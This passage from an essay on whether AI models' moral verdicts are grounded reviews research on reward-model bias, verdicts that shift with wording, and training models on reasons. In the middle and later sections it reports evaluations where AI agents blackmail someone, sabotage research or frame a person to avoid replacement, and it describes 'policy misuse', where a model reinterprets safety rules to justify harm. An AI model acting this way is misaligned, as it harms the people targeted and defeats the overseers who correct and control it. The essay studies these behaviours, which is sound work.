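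*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) found the same weakness in two newer models, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The researchers took pairs that a model had ranked correctly and used an algorithm to search for rewordings that kept the meaning but reversed the ranking. Because they were looking for failures, their success rates don't show how often ordinary rewording would reverse a ranking.

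In a 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Most of the models gave higher scores to more common words, although how often people use a word has nothing to do with how great the thing is. Some of this effect arose because positive words are common, but about half of the models still scored common words higher after the researchers allowed for that.

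Christian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings of more than 7,000 people, things and concepts with those of visitors to a public ranking website. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked them 6,591st on average. The researchers suspect that the names of minority groups appear mostly in responses that labellers rejected as harmful, and that the models therefore learned to give the names low scores. The models' ranking is troubling even though the website's visitors weren't a representative sample.

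Labels don't account for everything in a reward model's scores. Developers build reward models from existing language models, and a 2026 paper by Christian and colleagues compared some built from Meta's Llama with others built from Google's Gemma. One developer had trained a Llama-based model and a Gemma-based model on the same labels. On the question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma-based model scored "Love" highest.

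The researchers then trained their own pairs of models with identical data and settings. More labels narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it. With a third starting model, Qwen, a gap remained even then. The verdicts of such models therefore don't come only from labellers, just as two people could listen to all of Sofia's advice and come away with different values because of what each had read before meeting her.

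### How stable are the chatbots' own verdicts?

Users see the chatbot's answers, not the reward model's scores. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas that set a rule against the greater good, the models chose to do nothing more often than people did. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it.

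In a second study, with 490 participants, Cheung and colleagues found a bias that is harder to defend. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral questions, so its decision depended on the wording. Such a model might answer "no" when asked whether to report a colleague's fraud, and "no" again when asked whether to keep quiet about it. According to PsyPost's article on these experiments, the models, unlike people, still had this bias in more realistic dilemmas.

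Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested language models on dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. The car can hit pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers. Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements* reports that models sometimes chose differently when the researchers labelled the two options with letters instead of numbers. The labels aren't part of the case, so a model that changes its choice because of them clearly fails to treat like cases alike. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about the moral judgments of language models "cannot be upheld".

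The most detailed test comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then decided who was at fault: the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one. The researchers changed either the story or the way they asked for a verdict:

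| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---:|
| Removing a sentence, or changing or adding a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Adding a persuasive remark, such as what friends think | 10.8% |
| Retelling the story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for an explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Giving no instructions and letting the model respond freely | 55.0% |

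Some verdicts would have changed without any edit. When the researchers repeated the original question three times, the models gave at least one different verdict for about 8% of the stories. Trivial edits therefore seem to make little difference on average, but their effect varies between models. GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on only 4% of unchanged stories but changed 7% of its verdicts after trivial edits.

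The effect of retelling the story is more worrying, although it isn't necessarily a mistake. A sensible reader may distrust someone describing her own quarrel, and more readily believe an outside narrator's account of the same events. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also adapted their question to the form of the story, so the new question may have caused some of the changes in verdict.

Moving the same instructions to the system message is a better test, because it adds nothing to the story. The figure for free responses is less reliable, since another model sorted them into the categories, and two people who sorted a sample agreed on only 66% of the responses. Still, models blamed the narrator 38% of the time when they had to give a verdict first, but only 9% of the time on the same stories when they could respond freely. A person may therefore be told she was wrong if she asks for a verdict, but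 get sympathy and practical advice if she just tells the story.

Most of the instability was in unclear cases. When the stories were changed, verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54% of the time, compared with 9% for verdicts that the other person was at fault. In one unclear case, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him. His confidence might be evidence about his character, but it is hardly enough to change who was at fault.

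Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19% of their verdicts when the researchers changed how they asked. People can have the same weakness, since the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment were no more consistent when they had to stop and reflect.

Developers have replaced all four models in the main study, and its figures may not apply to the newer ones. But newer models aren't always more stable. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text, and found that some newer and larger versions gave up their moral judgments under pressure more easily than earlier or smaller ones. Developers do seem to have some control over stability. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models answer a moral questionnaire repeatedly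 while playing different characters. The steadiness of their answers varied more than tenfold, and almost all of the variation was between model families. Costa and colleagues suggest that this variation comes from the later stages of training, when developers use human feedback.

### Stable verdicts on the wrong feature

Even if a developer fixed all these problems, so that a chatbot gave the same verdict however anyone phrased the question, the verdict might still depend on the wrong thing.

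Delphi, an early system built to give moral verdicts, illustrates the difficulty. Its developers trained it directly on people's judgments, without a reward model. As they explain in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), they combined 1.7 million examples from existing datasets and kept the crowdworkers' judgments "as is". This worked well in one respect, since Delphi handled small changes of context better than the models in an earlier study, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

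But critics questioned what Delphi had learned. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, and answered "you shouldn't" about drinking coffee as a Mormon. The first is medical advice and the second is a religious rule. Both answers make sense, and a model could give them consistently, however the question was worded. It would then be responding to something like whether people would advise against an act, which isn't the same as whether the act is wrong.

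A prejudiced model can still meet the consistency demand if it always favours the same group, because cases that differ in a person's group differ in a non-moral feature. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine language models faced dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, such as race or sex, and found significant biases in all nine. Researchers who change only a person's race and expect the same verdict are relying on their own moral view that race doesn't matter here, which is surely right but doesn't follow from supervenience.

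The same distinction between stability and accuracy appears in robotics. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes reward models that score a robot's movements against a written instruction. Some were accurate on average but changed their scores when the researchers reworded the instruction, while others gave consistent scores that were systematically wrong.

A model can match people's moral judgments by relying on a feature that merely tends to accompany the relevant one, so comparing its verdicts with theirs doesn't show which features it responds to. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the papers focused mainly on whether models match human judgments in carefully chosen scenarios.

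Length is a likely example, since Wu and colleagues note that longer responses often win in preference data. If labellers preferred responses that took John's promise into account, and those responses also tended to be longer, a reward model that favoured long responses would agree with the labellers most of the time. To detect this, a researcher would need to pair a short response that mentions the promise with a long one that ignores it, because paraphrases of about the same length wouldn't reveal the problem.

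Even a chatbot that passed this test would depend on its labellers as John depends on Sofia. Its verdict would change when there was a promise because theirs did. It might also have learned how promises bear on other cases, but a correct verdict on this one wouldn't show that. The labellers may have known why the promise mattered, but their comparisons recorded only which response they preferred.

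## Does training a model on reasons make its moral verdicts grounded?

Developers can train a model on explanations as well as verdicts, or on documents that set out the values they want it to follow. Suppose such a model tells John that he may go to the cinema because he already gives a fair share to charity. The model may be like David, who could repeat why Joseph was charitable without seeing why the reason counted, or like a pupil who starts by repeating a teacher's reasons and comes to understand them.

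### What the model learns to reproduce

In one method, a developer gives a language model a written principle, such as a preference for honesty, and asks which of several responses fits it best. These rankings can replace labellers' comparisons in the usual training. Anthropic has trained its Claude models with a technique called Constitutional AI since 2023, and still has Claude rank possible responses against written principles. The responses needn't mention any principle, so a model trained on the rankings could learn the verdicts without the reasons.

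A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth points. For John's question, a developer might award one point for mentioning his promise to the homeless man, one for explaining why promises matter, and one for a verdict that takes the promise into account. Another model grades each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This rewards reasons directly, but a response could earn two points by discussing the promise well and then ignoring it in the verdict. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar propose a related method, in which researchers would collect many examples of good moral reasoning, train a verifier to recognise it, and use the verifier's judgments as rewards.

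A developer can also write out the reasons at length. Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude was a list of separate principles. The January 2026 version runs to 84 pages and, as Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, discusses the reasons for the values it is meant to instil. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* that it hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out for itself any rules the company might write.

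The company expects unexplained rules to generalise badly. For example, if it taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping people.

Claude models use the constitution to write several kinds of training material. Some are documents about the constitution, and a model learns the constitution's contents from these much as it learns facts from ordinary text. Others are conversations in which the responses follow the constitution, and a model learns to respond similarly by training on them.

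### How to tell David from the pupil

All of these methods could produce a model that gives John a good reason. Three kinds of test could show whether it can do more than repeat the reason:

1. **New cases that share the reason.** The researcher asks about a concert, or about a stranger who gives the same share of her income. The cases must be new, because a model may have read well-known dilemmas along with other people's answers.
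2. **Pairs that differ in one fact.** As in the earlier test of consistency, the verdict should change if John has made a promise, but not if only the day of the week is different.
3. **Checks on what produced the verdict.** The researcher adds a remark that John badly wants to see the film. If this reverses the verdict but the explanation still mentions only his donations, the explanation leaves out something that made the difference.

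It is best to score each pair as a whole. If half the cases include a promise, a model that always tells John he may go gets half of the verdicts right but none of the pairs. A model that guesses gets a quarter of the pairs. One that is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets 64% of the pairs (0.8 × 0.8).

David would do fairly well on the first test if the new cases closely resembled the old one. He would do worse on the second, because he doesn't know what could defeat the reason he was given. The third test detects when a respectable reason is offered for a verdict that came from somewhere else. That is a different fault, and David needn't have it.

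### Do reasons help with new cases?

The most direct comparison comes from Anthropic. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different sets of responses, all of which made acceptable choices:

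| Added training data | Rate of harmful choices |
|---|---:|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 responses that made the right choice in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Right choices with more ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 1% |
| Advice to users about the users' own dilemmas | About 1% |

Training on the right choices alone helped little, even though the training dilemmas closely resembled the test. Training on the advice worked as well as training on the larger set of dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It was also a stronger test of carrying a reason over to new cases, because the training examples involved users tempted to break the rules, while the test put the model in that position. The quality of the advice mattered too, as the rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the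 constitution better.

The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of reasons. To get responses with more ethical reasoning, the researchers added instructions about honesty, uncertainty and respect for human decisions, then removed them before training. These instructions may have changed other parts of the responses as well as the explanations. In a separate experiment, the model improved faster when the researchers added descriptions of software tools that no task required and made the background instructions more varied, though these changes supplied no moral reasons. So better behaviour doesn't always mean that a model has learned a reason.

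A second experiment shows more clearly what reasons can add. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by the value of affordable things, and the other's by pro-American values. They then taught both copies to express these same preferences. Afterward, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

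The two models had learned identical verdicts on cheese, but different reasons led them to different verdicts elsewhere. The cheese verdicts alone didn't determine how to judge other cases, just as John couldn't tell from Sofia's answer about the cinema whether it also applied to a concert. Training on the documents had given each model a way to judge those cases.

A critic could say that both models resemble David, since each adopted whichever reason the researchers supplied. A pupil who understood the subject might reject a bad reason. But the experiment couldn't test this, because there is no correct reason for preferring cream cheese. Researchers would need to train a model on sound moral verdicts paired with an irrelevant explanation, such as the day of the week, and see whether its verdicts were still sound when the day changed.

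Li and colleagues also compared explanations with more detailed rules. They wrote three versions of a document with the same five rules: one gave only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one, about as long as the second, added many subrules. Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful choices. Explanations did more to prevent what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the two models they tested, policy misuse fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

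Some of what a model learns in this way may still be recitation. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. The researchers worried that the models might memorise the constitution without adopting its values. But the experimental models that recalled the constitution better also tended to do better on open questions and the blackmail dilemma. The researchers conclude that the models had "somewhat" internalised it.

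They also found that the models' answers matched the constitution to different degrees depending on whether the question was what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and that this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. This fits the case of David, since a schoolboy can also describe his school's values better than he can apply them to his own life.

### Do models notice which facts matter?

The model is always supposed to refuse in the blackmail dilemmas, so it could get a perfect score without moral understanding by refusing in every situation. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same research, reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases. That is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the newer models can tell a threat from a legitimate warning. A paired case could test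 this by letting the agent report an executive's fraud through the proper channels, where speaking up would be right.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) calls for tests of this sort. It distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which the paper calls the facsimile problem.

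Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, told UAB Reporter (2026) that evaluations should vary both relevant and irrelevant facts. For example, deceiving a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The paper also recommends unfamiliar cases designed to mislead a model that relies on resemblance, such as one in which artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he allows that future ones might. However, the paper is a plan for research, and its tests have not yet shown which models would pass.

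*Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, offers some evidence about whether models notice relevant facts. Language models generally did better than laypeople on the usual short dilemmas, but several did worse when the researchers hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. The usual dilemmas are easier because their writer has already decided which facts to include. John's question mentions the money and the homeless man. If he had described his whole week, with the promise somewhere in the middle, the model would have had to find the promise before judging it.

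Snoswell and colleagues think nearly all existing evaluations share this flaw. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, only one required models to pick out the relevant facts from a stream of information, and only three tested whether models could identify when they needed more information. Sofia might ask John whether he had promised the money to anyone. Without that question, a model can apply its principles correctly to the facts it has and still give him the wrong answer.

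### Did the stated reason produce the verdict?

Snoswell and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't simply compare models' verdicts with a supposedly correct answer, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. They propose four standards for a reasonable agent: its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them with adequate reasons, it is consistent across morally similar situations, and its mistakes are reasonable.

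They add that a justification is valuable only if it expresses considerations the agent would treat as equally binding in similar cases. If a chatbot tells John that promises outweigh his wish to see a film, he needs to know whether it will give promises the same weight next week. This requirement closely resembles the constraint in Vogelmann's argument that a judge must carry over reasons as well as verdicts.

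None of the papers in the survey investigated whether models' justifications "genuinely grounded" their verdicts, although 48% asked models to justify their verdicts and 39% assessed how good the reasoning was. A model may therefore have scored well for a well-argued explanation that had no effect on its verdict.

The experiments on training don't fill this gap. They show that reasons in the training data affected how the models later behaved, but a reason can influence what a model learns without determining a particular answer. Kutasov and colleagues point out that by "reasoning" they mean the explanation a model gives the user, not its internal reasoning. Policy misuse also shows how the two can differ, since a model may cite a safety rule to support an action the rule was meant to prevent.

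Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models often changed their verdicts when they had to explain first, but this doesn't show that the verdicts follow from the reasons in the explanations. To test that, a researcher could change one step of the explanation, for instance by replacing "he made no promise" with "he promised the money", and let the model continue. If the verdict stays the same, either the model's verdict doesn't depend on whether he made a promise, or it doesn't depend on what the explanation says.

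People would often fail such tests too, since, as Roberts observed, they can reach a verdict first and look for the reason afterwards. It would be unfair to call a model's verdicts groundless for a fault that many human judgments share. But John can question Sofia over several years and learn when her explanations are reliable, whereas a new version of a chatbot may behave quite differently from the one he is used to.

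### Would passing the tests amount to understanding?

If a model passed all three kinds of test, defenders could say that it meets the supervenience requirement as well as a person does, even when the requirement is read as the grasp demand. Its verdicts would depend on the features that make acts right or wrong, and it could name those features and apply them to new cases. These are largely the abilities on Hills's list. It would be odd to credit a student with understanding because she could explain the role of a promise and recognise when it mattered, but deny it to a model that could do the same.

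Some think current models' moral verdicts are already close to grounded. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* invites readers to try any moral problem on a leading model and predicts a more sensible answer than most humans would give. It also treats models' sorting of acceptable requests from dangerous ones, for millions of users, as evidence of skill in a certain kind of moral reasoning. This evidence goes beyond agreement with textbook answers, since users' requests are varied and often unexpected, but it is still evidence of performance rather than competence.

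Critics can reply that a model might pass the tests and still only be repeating patterns from human explanations. If "only repeating" means that the model would fail on sufficiently new cases, researchers can test this, and Kilov and colleagues' harder dilemmas are a step in that direction. If the objection is supposed to hold however well the model does, it needs other support. Critics might say that understanding requires beliefs, and Hills's account does require believing both the moral claim and the reason for it. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, but if having a belief means being disposed to reason and act in certain ways, passing the tests would be good evidence of it.

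The critics' other complaint is that models lack moral concern. In one of the blackmail dilemmas, a model without this training described using a man's affair against him as an ethical "gray area" that "could be considered blackmail", then treated its goal as more important and went ahead. The model resembles Dishaw's fund manager, who knew that his plan was wrong but didn't count this against it. Snoswell and colleagues describe a similar gap in models generally, which they say are far better at grasping moral concepts than at acting on them.

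When the model faced the same dilemma after training on the advice for users, it considered several options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and unethical, and accepted its own replacement. It now treated the wrongness of an act as a reason not to do it, which is the part of understanding the fund manager lacked. So if concern means giving moral reasons their proper weight in decisions, training can apparently increase it, and experiments can measure it.

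If concern means a feeling, the tests can't settle whether the model has any. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude has some kind of consciousness. But a judge can meet the supervenience requirement, even on its strictest reading, without feeling anything. A model without feelings might lack virtue or moral worth, as Howell and Hills would say of some people who defer, but its verdicts could still be grounded.

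*Limitations of Computational Morality* raises a different worry, that people shouldn't easily defer to AI systems in moral judgment because they can't bear responsibility. This may be a good reason for John to make the final decision himself, but it doesn't show that a model's verdict is poor evidence. A dictionary can't bear responsibility either, and that doesn't make its definitions unreliable.

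### Are a company's principles testimony?

Claude's constitution contains many moral claims, and Anthropic gives reasons for them in the hope that Claude will agree. In that respect, the constitution is moral testimony with supporting arguments. Anthropic first had to decide which claims to include, and *Governing AI through character*, an article on Anthropic's public texts, points out that the company's own judgments often enter through its choice of principles, prompts and labels. The article calls turning varied moral views and disagreements into a portable principle, a score or an ordered list "moral compression". Someone who reads only the written principle may therefore not see the disagreements behind it.

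But a hearer can normally ask whether a speaker is trustworthy before believing her. Training changes a model's dispositions directly, which is more like upbringing. This difference affects whether the model is outsourcing its verdicts in Vogelmann's sense. If it tells John that he should keep his promise because the homeless man is relying on him, it isn't citing Anthropic's opinion as its reason. It resembles the woman who learned from her parents that killing innocent people is wrong but doesn't cite their opinion as her reason. A chatbot that found the same principle in its instructions and cited only the company's authority would be much closer to John.

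The constitution does call for something like deference in one area. Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when Claude is confident that ethics requires undermining it, because training is imperfect and could give a model bad values that nobody has noticed. This is close to Enoch's argument that someone who may be wrong should reduce the risk of harming others by relying on a better judge. The deference concerns action more than belief, since Claude can disagree with a decision and say so. A model could therefore understand the reason for oversight and still act against its own verdict in a particular case.

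Children also start with other people's moral claims, which they had no chance to evaluate first. If this made their later judgments groundless, hardly any adult would have a grounded moral judgment. According to testimonial foundationalism, all moral justification starts this way. Whether the later judgments are grounded depends on what children can eventually do with the claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes experiments, begun by Elliot Turiel in the 1970s, in which young children reacted very differently to one child hitting another and to someone wearing pyjamas to school. Adults forbid both, so the children had apparently learned more than a list of forbidden acts, although adults may have taught them the difference too.

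Young people also come to reject some of what they were taught. *Moral Development*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that societies which once accepted slavery and torture now prohibit them, and that values keep changing as the young challenge older generations. A model could show similar independence by finding a mistake in its constitution and explaining the mistake with reasons its developers hadn't supplied. This is hard to test while developers train models to agree with the document. Anthropic asked earlier Claude models for comments on the new constitution, but it had trained those models on its previous principles, so their approval would be weak evidence that the new reasons are good.
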